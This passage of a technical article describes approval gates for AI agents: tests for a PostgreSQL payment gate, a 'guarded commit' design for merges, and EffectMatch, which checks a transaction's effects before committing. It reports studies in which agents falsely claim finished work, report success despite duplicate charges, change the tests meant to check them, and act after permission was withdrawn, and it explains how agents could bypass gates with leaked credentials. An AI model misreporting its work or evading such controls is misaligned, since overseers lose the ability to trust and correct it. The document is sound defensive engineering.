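The database can't block calls made directly to the bank's API, so someone should also look for copies of the bank key on every machine where the agent or a script runs.

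### Every role in every state

Three roles handle payments in daily work. A payment can be in four states, because a released payment behaves differently once its approval has expired. With five operations, that makes 3 × 4 × 5 = 60 combinations, of which five should succeed:

| Operation | Who may do it | When | Allowed combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the amount | `payment_agent` | Proposed | 1 |
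| Release with no approval | Nobody | Never | 0 |
| Approve and release | `dana` | Proposed | 1 |
| Mark as sent | `payment_worker` | Released, approval still valid | 1 |
| Withdraw the approval | `dana` | Released, approval valid or expired | 2 |

With the tables and permissions as written, seven would succeed. Dana can also mark a released payment as sent, whether or not its approval has expired, because the approver role may write any permitted value to the status column. The worker would then never send the payment. The invariant still holds and the company loses no money, but Norwood Paper doesn't get paid. A view fixes this:

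```sql
CREATE VIEW payments_to_approve AS
  SELECT * FROM payments WHERE status IN ('proposed', 'released')
  WITH CHECK OPTION;

REVOKE UPDATE (status, approval_id) ON payments FROM approver;
GRANT SELECT, UPDATE (status, approval_id)
  ON payments_to_approve TO approver;
```

The approval service now changes payments through this view. `WITH CHECK OPTION` makes PostgreSQL reject any change that would take a payment out of the view, so Dana can't mark a payment as sent.

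Nobody needs to write 60 tests by hand, because SQL can loop over a list of roles and states. One of them looks like this:

```sql
BEGIN;
SELECT plan(1);
SET LOCAL SESSION AUTHORIZATION payment_agent;
SELECT throws_ok(
  'UPDATE payments SET status = ''released'' WHERE payment_id = 53',
  '42501', NULL, 'the agent cannot release a payment');
RESET SESSION AUTHORIZATION;
SELECT * FROM finish();
ROLLBACK;
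```

The code 42501 means that the role lacks permission. If the test didn't check for it, the test would accept any error, including one from a misspelt table name. The more common `SET ROLE` would leave `session_user` unchanged, so the gate would record the tester as the approver. Because `now()` returns the same time throughout a transaction, the tester has to create an approval that has already expired instead of waiting for one to expire.

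The five combinations that should succeed matter as much as the 55 that should fail, since a gate that blocked everything would pass all 55 of those tests. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* similarly recommends testing cases where a behaviour should occur as well as cases where it shouldn't. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) put four automatic checks in front of an airline booking agent's tools. One had a precision of only 5%, so very few of the calls it blocked should have been blocked.

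### Random sequences

Those tests each start from a clean state and try one operation, so they can miss faults that need several steps in an order nobody thought to write down. The *Stateful testing* documentation for Hypothesis, a Python testing library, describes how to look for such faults. The programmer supplies the individual operations, and Hypothesis generates sequences of them and looks for one that fails. It can also check an invariant after every step, which here means running the query.

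Hypothesis lets the programmer attach preconditions to an operation to skip steps that make no sense. A release operation can reasonably require that the payment exists, but requiring an approval would exclude the attempts the gate is meant to stop. The operation also has to catch the error when the database rejects a release, and then continue. This matters in Hegel, a similar tool for Rust, because it checks invariants only after an operation succeeds.

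If the operations include a second manager and an engineer repairing data, the software could generate this sequence:

1. The agent proposes payment 52, and Dana approves it with approval 9.
2. A second manager, whose page still shows the payment as proposed, also clicks "approve". The service writes approval 10. Its update matches no rows, because the payment is already released, but the transaction commits anyway.
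3. The worker uses approval 9 and pays Norwood Paper.
4. The engineer, logged in as `payment_owner`, sets the payment back to "released" and attaches the newest approval, number 10.
5. The worker pays Norwood Paper again.

The invariant query returns nothing at any point, because the payment always has a matching approval. The test needs a second query that looks for payments the worker has claimed twice:

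```sql
SELECT a.payment_id
FROM spent_approvals s JOIN approvals a USING (approval_id)
WHERE s.spent_by = 'payment_worker'
GROUP BY a.payment_id HAVING count(*) > 1;
```

The repair in the service is small. It should roll back the approval unless the update changed exactly one payment.

### Races

pgTAP runs its tests over one connection, so it can't make two programs compete. PostgreSQL's developers have a separate tool for that, which PostgreSQL's *Isolation tests* describes. A test file divides SQL commands into sessions, each with its own connection. Unless the file lists particular orders, the tool runs all of them.

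One case is an edit that arrives while Dana is approving. The approval service has three steps (write the approval, release the payment, commit) and the agent has two (change the amount to £18,400, commit), so there are ten ways to interleave them. Three are impossible because a connection would have to send its next command while still waiting for a lock, so the file has to list the other seven by hand. In all seven, either the edit or the release fails, whichever comes second.

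If two workers take the same payment in four steps each, their steps can be arranged in 70 orders, but only eight can occur because the second worker waits for the first to release its lock and then gets no row. The test file continues where a real worker would stop, so it also confirms that nobody can use approval 9 twice.

### Removing each constraint

All these tests could pass even when the gate is broken if they are too weak to detect the fault. To check, the tester can remove one constraint at a time from a copy of the database and confirm that at least one test fails. PostgreSQL can restore a removed constraint by rolling back the transaction, so each trial takes little effort.

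This is a form of mutation analysis, a way to judge tests by deliberately introducing faults. Wright (2015) applied it to databases in *Mutation Analysis of Relational Database Schemas*. McMinn, Wright and Kapfhammer (2015) tried it on PostgreSQL and two other systems in *The Effectiveness of Test Coverage Criteria for Relational Database Schema Integrity Constraints*. Tests built to the simplest standard caught as few as 12% of the altered schemas, while those built to the most advanced caught up to 96%.

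Removing `release_needs_approval` from the payment gate should let Dana release payment 53, and removing `approval_matches_payment` should let the agent change an approved amount. The existing tests would catch both removals, but they could miss the removal of `NOT NULL` from `requested_by` in the approvals table. Suppose the tests try self-approval in two ways, with Dana's own name as the requester and with a false name. The check stops the first and the foreign key stops the second, so both tests still pass without the `NOT NULL`. But Dana could then approve Dana's own request by leaving the requester empty, because neither the check nor the foreign key rejects a null. The suite needs a third test that tries self-approval with a null requester.

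Sometimes removing a constraint cannot make any test fail. Without the `NOT NULL` on the approval's `payee`, for example, a manager could write an approval with no payee, but no payment could ever match it. Wright, Kapfhammer and McMinn (2014), in *The Impact of Equivalent, Redundant and Quasi Mutants*, developed methods to find and discard such harmless alterations automatically. For a gate with a dozen constraints, a person can review the alterations that no test catches.

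The same approach works for permissions. If the tester grants `payment_agent` the right to update the whole table and no test fails, the tests aren't checking permissions properly.

### A small formal model

Random tests may never generate the sequence that ends in a double payment. A model checker would find it if the model included the same steps, because it works through every state that a simplified description of the system can reach. A description of one payment could contain:

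- its status, which has 3 values
- its amount, either £1,840 or £18,400, so 2 values
- the approval attached to it, which is none, the first or the second, so 3 values
- each of two approvals, which is either unwritten or written for one of the two amounts and then unused or used, so 5 values each
- how often the worker has paid the bank, from 0 to 2 times, so 3 values

That gives 3 × 2 × 3 × 5 × 5 × 3 = 1,350 states, many of which the rules make unreachable. A computer can check all of them almost instantly. Marking the payment as sent and calling the bank are separate steps in the model, so the check also covers a worker crashing between them, which is hard to time in a real test. Two such payments have 1,350 × 1,350 = 1,822,500 states, so the model has to stay small.

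A formal model can also expose a design fault before anyone has written the tables, but it covers only what its description includes. A description of this gate would probably omit PostgreSQL's treatment of nulls, so checking the model would not reveal the problem with the empty requester. Hypothesis needs no formal model and runs against the real database, so it is the better place to start.

### When an agent is part of the test

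None of these tests needs an AI model, because a script can send the forbidden commands more reliably. Runs with a real agent are still useful, since an agent may find a route that nobody listed. But the tester has to judge those runs by the state of the database rather than the agent's report.

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied failed runs of customer-service agents. In 45% of the failures on airline tasks and 47% on retail tasks, the agent claimed to have completed something that the records showed it hadn't. The figure was 3% for telecom tasks, where the simulated user could check the state independently. Using AI judges to read the transcripts didn't help much. None scored above 0.65 on these tasks, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, partly because they took confident closing messages as evidence of success.

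An error log isn't enough either, because in 78% of the failures that Reddy and colleagues observed with a cheap model, the agent left the database in a wrong state and no tool reported an error. *StateAct* (2026) describes a checker that reads only the task and the machine's stored data, not the agent's messages. A payment test can do the same by running the invariant query under its own login. It should also compare the other tables before and after, because an approved change can have unapproved side effects. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an extra notification.

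If the agent never tries to release payment 53, an empty query result doesn't show whether the gate works. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example of this problem in agents that operate phones. One agent, AutoGLM 9B, avoided harm in 90.5% of risky situations, but it took the safe action in only 19.0% and did nothing useful in the other 71.5%.

Reddy and colleagues' checks blocked something in 83 of 250 runs, but in 24 of the 50 tasks they never blocked anything. In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026), one set of rules would have blocked something in 24 of 100 runs with one model and 7 of 200 with another. All of these models are older than the current ones, so the rates may not apply today, but a team that changes models can expect its own rate to change.

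A test report should give the number of attempted violations as well as the number that succeeded. In one condition of *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026), Llama 3.1 attempted a violation in 82% of cases and succeeded in 41%, so counting only successful violations would have missed half the attempts. The test can't log attempts to an ordinary table in the same transaction, because PostgreSQL would discard the log entry along with the rejected change. PostgreSQL's server log keeps the errors, but not the updates that matched no rows.

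The checks that Reddy and colleagues built let a call through if a check crashes. That suits an experiment on how often agents succeed, but a payment gate should block the call. A tester can verify this by locking the approvals table, setting a short time limit on waiting for the lock and confirming that the release fails.

### Checks in production

The invariant query can run every few minutes in production, under a login that can only read the two tables, and alert someone if it returns a row. An alert should also go out if the query hasn't run, because a broken job reports no violations either. A payment made with a stray copy of the bank key leaves no row for the query to find, so the comparison with the bank statement should also look for transfers that match no recorded payment.

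The query can also miss a rule that somebody disabled and restored between two runs. PostgreSQL's event triggers can run code whenever somebody changes the schema. According to PostgreSQL's *Overview of Event Trigger Behavior*, they respond to commands that create, alter or drop objects and to most grants and revocations. An error in the trigger can cancel the change, so the company could use one to block changes to the payments table outside planned migrations.

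But event triggers don't respond to changes in role membership, so `GRANT approver TO payment_agent` wouldn't raise an alarm. A change to the event trigger itself wouldn't raise one either.

A nightly job should therefore compare the roles, memberships, permissions and constraints with a saved list, including whether each constraint is enforced. The obvious sources for the permissions are incomplete. begriffs' *role_table_grants*, a copy of a page from the PostgreSQL manual, explains that the view of that name omits tables opened to everyone through a grant to `PUBLIC`. The related view in begriffs' *table_privileges* covers only roles that the current login can use, so a check run from a read-only login could get an empty list and pass. pgTAP's `column_privs_are()` is better because it tests what a named role can do. The test would fail if `payment_agent` could do anything to the status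 column besides read it. Atlas, which makes schema management software, has a guide to running this kind of check on a live database.

The company can also keep testing the gate. A nightly job could try to release an unapproved one-penny payment to the company's own account, in a transaction that it always rolls back. If the release succeeds, the job raises an alarm before the rollback, and the payment never reaches the worker.

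The same tests should run after each PostgreSQL update, because the gate depends on the database's permission checks. PostgreSQL's developers fixed 52 security vulnerabilities on 12 November 2026, according to Help Net Security's *PostgreSQL security update fixes 52 vulnerabilities, ends support for PostgreSQL 14* (2026). The least severe let someone run certain functions without permission. Many of the others could let an attacker run code on the server, and the gate's constraints can't stop someone who controls the server. Version 14 will get no more fixes, so a company still running it has to upgrade to keep the gate secure.

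## Guarded commits: approval records for actions outside the database

The payment gate could protect its own tables, but it could only send the bank a transfer request. Outside services also carry out many other irreversible actions, such as merging code, publishing an article or sending an email, and they don't check the company's approvals table first. *Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) describes an approval gate for these actions. The system stores each approval as part of the workflow that leads to the action, and only a component that checks the approval has the key to the outside service.

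### A code change written by an agent

One example is a coding agent that opens a pull request on GitHub. A pull request is a proposed set of changes to a program's code, and merging it adds them to the main version. This one changes source files, tests and the deployment configuration, which controls how the program goes live. The team can reverse a merge with another change, but by then the new code may have run for hours and emailed every customer.

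A reviewer should therefore read the changes and the test results before the merge, but *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (2026) found that between 43.1% and 56.2% of agents' pull requests of this kind were merged without human review. Teams often rely on automatic tests instead. But deployment configuration can include the settings for those tests, so the agent may have changed the checks that are supposed to catch its mistakes.

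Before agents, the person who approved a merge usually also performed it, using their own login. An agent may have its own merge credential while the reviewer reads the changes somewhere else, so the agent can merge without waiting for the reviewer's decision.

### The parts of a guarded commit

"Commit" here means carrying out the irreversible action, which is the merge in this example. The design has four main parts:

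- **Plan:** the workflow's steps and the possible routes through them. One step is a human barrier, where the run waits for a reviewer to approve, edit or reject the change.
- **Snapshot:** a stored copy of what the reviewer saw, including the code changes, the test results and the version of the software that displayed them.
- **Ledger:** a list of approval records that programs can add to but not alter. Each record identifies the reviewer, the snapshot, the policy version and a hash of the approved code.
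- **Commit adapter:** the only program with the merge credential. It checks the approval record and then calls GitHub.

A separate program, the transaction manager, starts each run. It sets the policy version and the cutoff for the older ledger entries the run may read. The agent can't change either.

Before a merge, the adapter needs an approval record detailed enough to compare with the pending action, and it has to block the merge if the two don't match. The record must identify which version of the code the approver read, which policy applied and which route the workflow took. Many companies already log approvals, but an entry such as "Alice approved" doesn't authorise a merge because it lacks these details. Usually no program reads the entry before the merge either, so the merge would go ahead even if the entry were missing.

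The snapshot also helps with later investigations, as long as the reviewer relied only on its contents. If the agent's owner told Alice in a chat message that the change was harmless, the ledger won't include that message.

### Four conditions for a merge

The adapter merges the pull request only if all four of these conditions hold:

1. **Barrier coverage.** The run must have passed the type of approval that its route requires. Suppose any developer may approve a documentation change, but deployment configuration needs a security reviewer. Alice, a developer, approves the agent's pull request. The adapter refuses to merge it because it changes deployment configuration.
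2. **Pinned policy and ledger.** The decision must use the policy version and ledger position fixed at the start of the run. Suppose a security reviewer approves the change under policy 11, the company adopts policy 12 and the agent starts a new run. The adapter refuses to use the old approval for the new run.
3. **Matching artifact.** The code must have the same hash as the approved code. If the agent adds one more line after the approval, the adapter refuses.
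4. **Safe reuse.** If the system reuses an earlier decision, that decision must still be valid for the new case. Suppose the same change comes up again and the system finds Bob's approval from March. If Bob is no longer a security reviewer, the adapter refuses.

After a refusal, the system checks the plan again or asks for a new decision, depending on what failed.

For the first condition, the adapter needs a reliable account of the route. The software running the workflow provides this account, or the system reconstructs it from signed records of each step. The model never supplies it, because a model could list an approval step that it had skipped.

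Bindschaedler and colleagues tested the coverage check on 999 artificial plans. They injected three types of fault: a missing approval, an approval of the wrong type, and an approval that covered only some of the routes. The check accepted every sound plan and rejected every faulty one. This is good evidence that the algorithm works, but they didn't test whether an agent could get around the adapter. The plans also had no loops. A workflow that sends changes back for correction would need each round written out in advance.

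The third condition resembles the payment gate's binding to payee and amount, except that the approved content is in someone else's system. The agent could push another change after the adapter compares the hashes but before GitHub merges. To prevent this, the caller can give GitHub's merge API the hash of the latest change it expects, and GitHub returns an error if the branch has changed. The hash is optional, so whoever writes the adapter has to remember to include it.

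Products often get this matching wrong. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 security advisories from three agent products, all for flaws that have since been fixed. In 12 of them, the product did something the approval hadn't covered, even though nothing had changed since the approval. For example, Cursor showed users a command without some of its arguments. In the other five, something changed after the approval. For example, the agent OpenClaw ran a script that someone had rewritten after the user approved it. A hash prevents this only if it covers the script's contents as well as its name.

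### Approvals withdrawn before the merge

Fixing the policy at the start of a run makes the run easier to audit, but the adapter may then apply outdated rules. Suppose a run starts on Monday under policy 11 and a reviewer approves the change. On Tuesday the company bans all deployment changes while it investigates a fault. On Wednesday the adapter checks the approval against policy 11 and merges the change. An OpenClaw advisory describes a similar case, in which a queued action still ran after somebody had tightened the policy. The vendor treated this as a vulnerability. The four conditions also don't include a check for whether the reviewer has withdrawn the approval.

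Santos-Grueiro proposes a stricter rule, that the approval must still be valid when the action takes effect. In the study's tests, agents fixed bugs and published the results, while the release owner silently withdrew permission partway through. When the publishing service checked only that the code hadn't changed, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 published to production in all 12 of their runs. When it also checked the permission, they never published to production, and in 11 of the 12 runs they published to staging instead, which the instructions allowed.

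The facts must also come from the same approval. Suppose approval 3 covers version 7 of a support ticket. The ticket changes to version 8, and a manager gives approval 4 for the new version but then withdraws it. If a program checks separately whether any approval is still valid and whether any approval covers version 8, both checks pass, even though nobody currently approves changing version 8.

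A database can lock an approval and a payment together, but no lock covers both a company's ledger and GitHub. For separate services, Santos-Grueiro proposes a reservation, a permission for one exact action that works once and soon expires. The service carrying out the action has to check the reservation and use it up in the same step. A company can't add that step to GitHub, but immediately before calling the merge API, the company's adapter can check whether the approval has been withdrawn. This leaves perhaps a second in which a withdrawal would be missed, which is probably acceptable for most teams.

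### When the outside service fails halfway

Suppose the adapter asks a payment company to charge a customer and gets no reply. Either the request or the reply may have been lost, so retrying could charge the customer twice. Retrying after the payment worker crashes carries the same risk.

Bindschaedler and colleagues have the adapter retry with an idempotency key, an identifier that lets the service recognise a repeated request. The adapter computes the key from the approval record, so every attempt under one approval has the same key. According to Stripe's *Idempotent requests*, the payment company saves the result of the first request and returns it for any repeat. It reports an error if the details have changed, so nobody can reuse the key for a larger charge. But Stripe may remove keys after 24 hours, so a charge that fails on Friday evening and is retried on Monday could go through twice,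 even with the same key.

In the opposite failure, the service acts but no record reaches the ledger. The workflow then blocks further actions on the same target or asks for a new review.

Instead of relying on a key, an agent can check whether an action went through before retrying it. Li (2026) tested this in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, using 25,930 runs with simulated services that sometimes failed. When only the reply was lost, the strongest models almost always checked first and repeated the action in 0.5% of runs. They repeated it in 56% of runs when the first request was still on its way. For example, an agent might check after 30 seconds, find no charge and send a second request, only for the first to arrive a minute later.

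Waiting longer works if the delay has a known limit. In a test where requests could arrive up to two hours late, waiting an hour before checking still left duplicates in 16% of runs. Checking can't solve this completely, because a lost request and a very late one look the same until the late one arrives.

Offering keys for every action reduced duplicates from 28% to 4% of runs. The remaining duplicates came from agents that left the key out of the first request or changed it for the retry, for example by adding "-retry1". An adapter that always computes the key from the approval record would avoid both mistakes. The agents' reports would be little help in finding duplicates, since agents reported success in 90% of the runs that had one.

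Merging a pull request is easier to retry than charging a card, because a pull request can merge only once and the adapter can check through GitHub's API whether it already has. Email is harder to retry, because the recipient gets a second copy if the first attempt succeeded, unless the mail service accepts idempotency keys.

### Reusing approvals and skipping reviews

Approving every action takes reviewers a lot of time, so the design allows two alternatives to a new review. Each adds a record to the ledger, and the adapter checks that record like any other.

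The system can reuse an earlier approval if the policy and the case are the same and the earlier reviewer is still qualified. Two pull requests count as the same case if they make the same changes to the same repository and the automatic checks give the same results. The system ignores differences that can't matter, such as the order of the files, but it doesn't look for cases that are merely similar. The new approval record must point to a human decision or an authorised rule, never to another reuse.

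A rule can also exempt a class of cases from review, such as pull requests that change only documentation. The rule's author must state which cases it covers, which automatic checks must pass, what those checks can't detect and how to reverse a mistake.

Bindschaedler and colleagues replayed 271,035 public records of past decisions to see how many reviews each method would avoid. They also counted how often the result would differ from what the person had decided. The percentages are shares of all the records in each row:

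| Past decisions | Records | Avoided by reuse | Disagreement | Avoided by reuse and rules | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' pull requests | 33,056 | 0.9% | 0.04% | 8.5% | 0.1% |
| Machine translations of Wikipedia articles | 236,532 | 16.8% | 5.3% | 25.0% | 10.6% |
| Suggestions from a writing assistant | 1,447 | 72.0% | 27.6% | 72.0% | 27.6% |

Pull requests rarely repeat exactly, so reuse avoids almost no reviews. The documentation rule avoids more, and about 1% of the reviews avoided in that row would have ended differently.

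For writing suggestions, about 38% of the reused decisions differed from the writer's actual choices. One likely reason is that the software compared the preceding text and the prompt but not the suggestion itself, so it could accept a suggestion because the writer had accepted a different one in the same place. Similarly, the translation comparison covered the original text but not the machine's draft. Exact matching is safe only if it compares everything the reviewer would consider.

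The public records contained no information about reviewers' credentials, so these figures show how often cases repeat, not how often a company could properly reuse an approval. In a separate test on invented credentials, the credential check blocked every invalid one, but this result gives little indication of how often real credentials would be out of date.

### A rule that skipped the wrong reviews

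In the translation records, one rule skipped review for short passages from low-risk subject areas if they used the right glossary terms and kept the structure of the original. It avoided another 8.2% of reviews, but the translator had changed the text in about 63% of those cases, which added disagreements in 5.2% of all records.

The ledger helped find the cause because each record includes the rule or earlier decision behind it, so an investigator can group the disagreements by rule and see which one produced them. Only one rule was active here, though, so comparing results with and without it would have led to the same answer. The ledger would be more useful at a company with fifty rules, but Bindschaedler and colleagues didn't test that or compare their system with a live one.

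They also ran a keyword search for reasons behind the 25,004 disagreements in all the avoided translation reviews, including those avoided by reuse. It labelled 3,444 of them. In those, translators had mostly smoothed awkward sentences or moved phrases around, which the rule's checks couldn't detect. The other 86% are unexplained. Some of these edits may have been matters of taste, so a disagreement isn't necessarily an error, but a rule that differs from translators most of the time shouldn't replace them.

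Meta exempts some code changes from human review. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, a system that has reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged more than 331,000. Many of the changes come from an AI tool that works from standard prompts. A prompt's changes can skip human review only if the prompt has a 60-day record of no production incidents, few reversals and few rejections by reviewers. Each prompt also has a daily limit, and Meta permanently blocks some prompts that have caused incidents. A person always reviews changes to code under financial reporting controls.

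Engineers reversed RADAR's changes a third as often as other changes, and RADAR's changes caused incidents at a fiftieth of the rate. Much of that difference may be because RADAR only accepts changes that already look safe.

The translation rule would probably have failed Meta's test, since translators kept changing the text. Bindschaedler and colleagues require a rule to state its scope and don't accept that past agreement alone can authorise it. A company could sensibly require a rule to pass Meta's test and state its scope. It would also have to keep sending reviewers a sample of cases after the rule takes effect, because they can't reject changes they never see.

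### Comparison with existing approval systems

According to GitHub's *About protected branches*, a team can require approvals before anyone merges into an important branch. GitHub records the state of the changes when somebody approves them, and a team can choose to have it cancel the approval if the changes are later modified. By default, though, the rules don't apply to administrators. A guarded commit stores the test results and policy version with the approval, but GitHub doesn't.

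A required approval on GitHub also might not come from a person. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced that the AI reviewer can give approvals if an administrator turns this on. A guarded commit would record that an automatic rule made the decision, and the policy would have to allow such decisions.

Permission prompts in products such as Claude Code and Cursor don't create a record that the adapter could check at the merge. Workflow engines, which run business processes step by step, can make a process wait for approval, but they don't normally store what the approver saw or check whether an earlier approval still applies. Bindschaedler and colleagues found no system that met all four conditions without extra work, though a company could build the checks into a workflow engine.

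They also acknowledge that their design adds little if a company's process already does the same things. A small team that merges only on GitHub could get much of the protection by cancelling outdated approvals and applying the rules to administrators. The full design makes more sense for a company that must later prove what a reviewer saw, or that wants one gate for merging, publishing and payments.

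### Keeping the credential away from the agent

The design depends on credential confinement, because an agent with its own merge credential can bypass the adapter. Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that Claude Code and Cursor restrict access to files and networks but typically run terminal commands with access to the user's own credentials. They don't solve this problem for any particular product.

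They suggest three ways to confine the credential, which a company can combine:

- The transaction manager can create a short-lived token for one run, one action and one version of the code, and give it only to the adapter.
- The network can block the agent from reaching the merge API, so that requests have to go through a proxy that checks for approval.
- The operating system can isolate the agent's tools from the credential and let them do only one thing with it, which is to ask the adapter for a merge.

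On GitHub, an agent needs permission to write to the repository's contents to push its own work, and the merge API requires the same permission. Narrowing the token's permissions therefore can't stop an agent that can push a branch from also trying to merge it, so a branch rule has to block the merge.

GitHub's Copilot cloud agent avoids the problem by never running the push command itself. GitHub's software pushes the agent's changes, and only to one branch. The agent can't approve or merge a pull request, and the person who asked for the change can't approve it either. The payment gate doesn't restrict the requester this way, so Dana could tell the agent to propose a payment and then approve it.

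Other designs hide the key from the agent. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a healthcare system that runs a small proxy next to each agent. The proxy adds the key to the agent's requests and forwards them. *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) proposes a similar broker that offers the agent a few narrowly defined actions. Both make it much harder for an agent to leak a key, but hiding a key doesn't by itself stop the agent from using it. The healthcare proxy limits the rate, destination and size of requests. If it allowed merge requests, the agent could merge unapproved code without seeing the key. A proxy can serve as the commit adapter only if it also checks the approval record.

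The company also has to trust more software than it did with the payment gate. The transaction manager, the plan checker, the ledger and the adapter all have to work correctly, and an attacker who controls any of them can defeat the gate. An attacker who controls only the agent can block merges but can't forge an approval, provided the agent can't reach any copy of the merge credential.

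## EffectMatch: checking what a transaction changed before it commits

The commit adapter in a guarded commit checks that the code it is about to merge is the code somebody approved, but it doesn't check what else changes when the action takes effect. EffectMatch, a system Zhang and colleagues built for AI agents working on business data, checks the result as well as the request. It runs an approved command provisionally, records what the command changed, and makes the changes permanent only if they match a list approved beforehand.

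### An invoice and an unexpected notification

Suppose an agent asks to mark invoice 4711 as paid, and the application approves changing its status from "pending" to "paid". The agent's command changes only that status, but a database trigger adds a row to a notifications table whenever an invoice is paid. The command succeeds, and the database now contains a notification that nobody approved. If another program emails the supplier about each new notification, the supplier gets an unapproved email too.

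The payment gate's constraints wouldn't prevent this, because they only check payments and approvals, and the notification is in another table.

According to PostgreSQL's *Overview of Trigger Behavior*, a trigger that runs before a change can also alter the new values or skip the row. Triggers can set off other triggers, with no direct limit on the length of the chain. If a foreign key is set to delete a customer's orders along with the customer, any triggers on the orders table run as well. Even a manager who reads the agent's command carefully can't tell what it will do without knowing about these triggers and foreign keys.

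Zhang and colleagues illustrate the problem with 38 pairs of runs that looked identical before execution, though one run in each pair had a hidden side effect. An approver who sees only the request has to make the same decision for both runs, so allowing a harmless run also allows the harmful one paired with it. GPT-5.6 Sol, acting as the approver, allowed both runs in 8 pairs and refused or escalated both in the other 30, which stopped 30 harmful runs but also held up 30 harmless ones. A person with the same information would face the same limit. Checking the result after execution correctly distinguished the harmful run from the harmless one in all 38 pairs.

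### Approving a result instead of a command

Before the command runs, the application lists the changes it will accept. For the invoice, it lists only one change, the status of invoice 4711 going from "pending" to "paid". Everything else in the tables that EffectMatch covers must stay the same.

Other lists take more work. In one test, a customer wants to cancel whatever can still be cancelled in order ORD-7281, which contains a phone that has arrived and a phone case that hasn't shipped. A call such as "cancel order" doesn't specify which item to keep or how much to refund. The approved list does:

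- The case's status changes from "confirmed" to "cancelled".
- Its refund amount becomes 35, the price the customer paid.
- Its refund method becomes "split", because the customer paid with a split payment.
- The order's status changes from "partially delivered" to "partially cancelled".

When the experimenters changed the refund to 36, EffectMatch rejected the result, even though the cancellation was otherwise correct.

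A list can also be too coarse. If the list for the invoice contained only "one update to the invoices table", the check would catch the extra notification but not a change to the wrong invoice. In another test, the agent imports 200 customers, and a list that specified only 200 new rows would match an import with a misspelt name.

The agent can't write the list itself, because a mistaken agent would approve its own mistake. In EffectMatch, the list comes from the application's rules, and either a user or a company policy confirms it. EffectMatch is a human approval gate only if the company requires a person to confirm the list. Showing the person a list they can check is a separate problem.

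The approval covers one attempt. It records who gave it, when it expires, and the version of the data and the plan it was based on. If the company blocklists the supplier after approving the payment, the approval is no longer valid because the data has changed. *Authority at Commit Time* (2026) describes a more selective rule, under which an approval stays valid after unrelated changes as long as everything it depended on is still current. As with approvals that wait for a background job, someone has to choose which facts the approval depends on, and if they forgot the blocklist, the payment would go through.

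Like the payment worker, EffectMatch marks the approval as used before it acts, so after a crash the company needs a new one.

### Inside the held transaction

A PostgreSQL transaction lets a program see the result of its own commands before it commits them. EffectMatch uses this to inspect the changes while it can still discard them. A simplified version for the invoice looks like this:

```sql
BEGIN;
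LOCK TABLE invoices, notifications IN SHARE ROW EXCLUSIVE MODE;
UPDATE invoices SET status = 'paid' WHERE invoice_id = 4711;
SET CONSTRAINTS ALL IMMEDIATE;
SELECT table_name, operation, count(*) FROM change_log
  WHERE run_id = 83 GROUP BY table_name, operation;
--  invoices       UPDATE  1
--  notifications  INSERT  1
ROLLBACK;
```

The lock stops other programs from changing the two tables during the check. Without it, EffectMatch might blame the agent for somebody else's notification.

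EffectMatch gets its change log from triggers that the administrator has added to every covered table. These triggers record each write and the run it belongs to, whether the write came from the agent's command or from another trigger.

PostgreSQL can postpone some triggers until the end of the transaction. `SET CONSTRAINTS ALL IMMEDIATE` makes them run early, so their writes are in the log before the comparison. If EffectMatch skipped this command, a postponed trigger could add the notification during the commit, after the check had passed.

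The log contains an insertion that isn't on the approved list, so EffectMatch rolls back both changes. The invoice is still pending and there is no notification. If the log had matched, EffectMatch would have checked again that the data, the log and the database's settings were unchanged, and then committed. It issues a single-use permit for the exact result it checked, so a program can't get a "paid" invoice through the check and then save a "cancelled" one.

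The agent must not control this connection, because it could then send `COMMIT` before the comparison. EffectMatch therefore accepts only operations that the administrator has set up and commands that change data.

### Three verdicts

The comparison has three possible verdicts:

| Verdict | Meaning | Example with invoice 4711 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | EffectMatch has a complete record of the changes, and they match the list. | Only the status changes, from "pending" to "paid". EffectMatch commits. |
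| Diverged | The record is complete but doesn't match. | A trigger adds a notification, or the status stays "pending". EffectMatch rolls back. |
| Indeterminate | EffectMatch can't establish that its record is complete. | The connection fails just after EffectMatch sends `COMMIT`, so it doesn't know whether the invoice is paid. It blocks any task that depends on the answer. |

If part of the log is missing while the transaction is still open, EffectMatch rolls the transaction back, so the invoice is certainly still pending.

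A missing change counts as a mismatch too. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* gives an example in which an agent tells a hotel guest it has requested a quiet room, but the special requests field is still empty. EffectMatch would reject that booking as "diverged" if the approved list included the request.

EffectMatch records what happened in a journal, which later tasks must read before they start. For example, a program that reconciles paid invoices runs only if the journal shows that the payment matched. In 90 test runs, the process crashed after saving a correct result but before writing to the journal. None of the later tasks ran, and a person or another program would have had to resolve each case. When the journal and the invoices are in the same database, a company could presumably avoid this by writing both in one transaction.

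### Changes that escape the transaction

A rollback undoes only what happened inside the transaction, and the log covers only the tables that have recording triggers. Suppose a developer's invoice trigger calls `dblink_exec` to add a notification to the marketing department's database. According to PostgreSQL's *dblink_exec*, this function runs a command in another database over a separate connection. EffectMatch's log wouldn't contain the notification, so the comparison would still report a perfect match, and rolling back the invoice wouldn't remove the notification.

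Before running a command, EffectMatch checks every way the agent's database login could cause a lasting effect. Each must be either observed, like a write to a covered table, or blocked, like network access. If one is neither, such as an unfamiliar function, EffectMatch rejects the command, even if the command doesn't call that function itself, because a trigger might.

EffectMatch repeats this check just before committing, because an administrator can change permissions between the two checks. In one test, the experimenters granted a new database permission after the command had run. The repeated check stopped all 20 attempts, while a version that relied only on the first check committed all 20. The saved data was correct in every case, but EffectMatch's record was no longer guaranteed to be complete.

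Even a proper rollback doesn't undo everything. PostgreSQL doesn't reset a sequence, the counter that numbers new rows, so if EffectMatch rejects a new invoice, its number stays unused. This matters mainly to companies that need an unbroken series of invoice numbers.

### Services that can't hold a change

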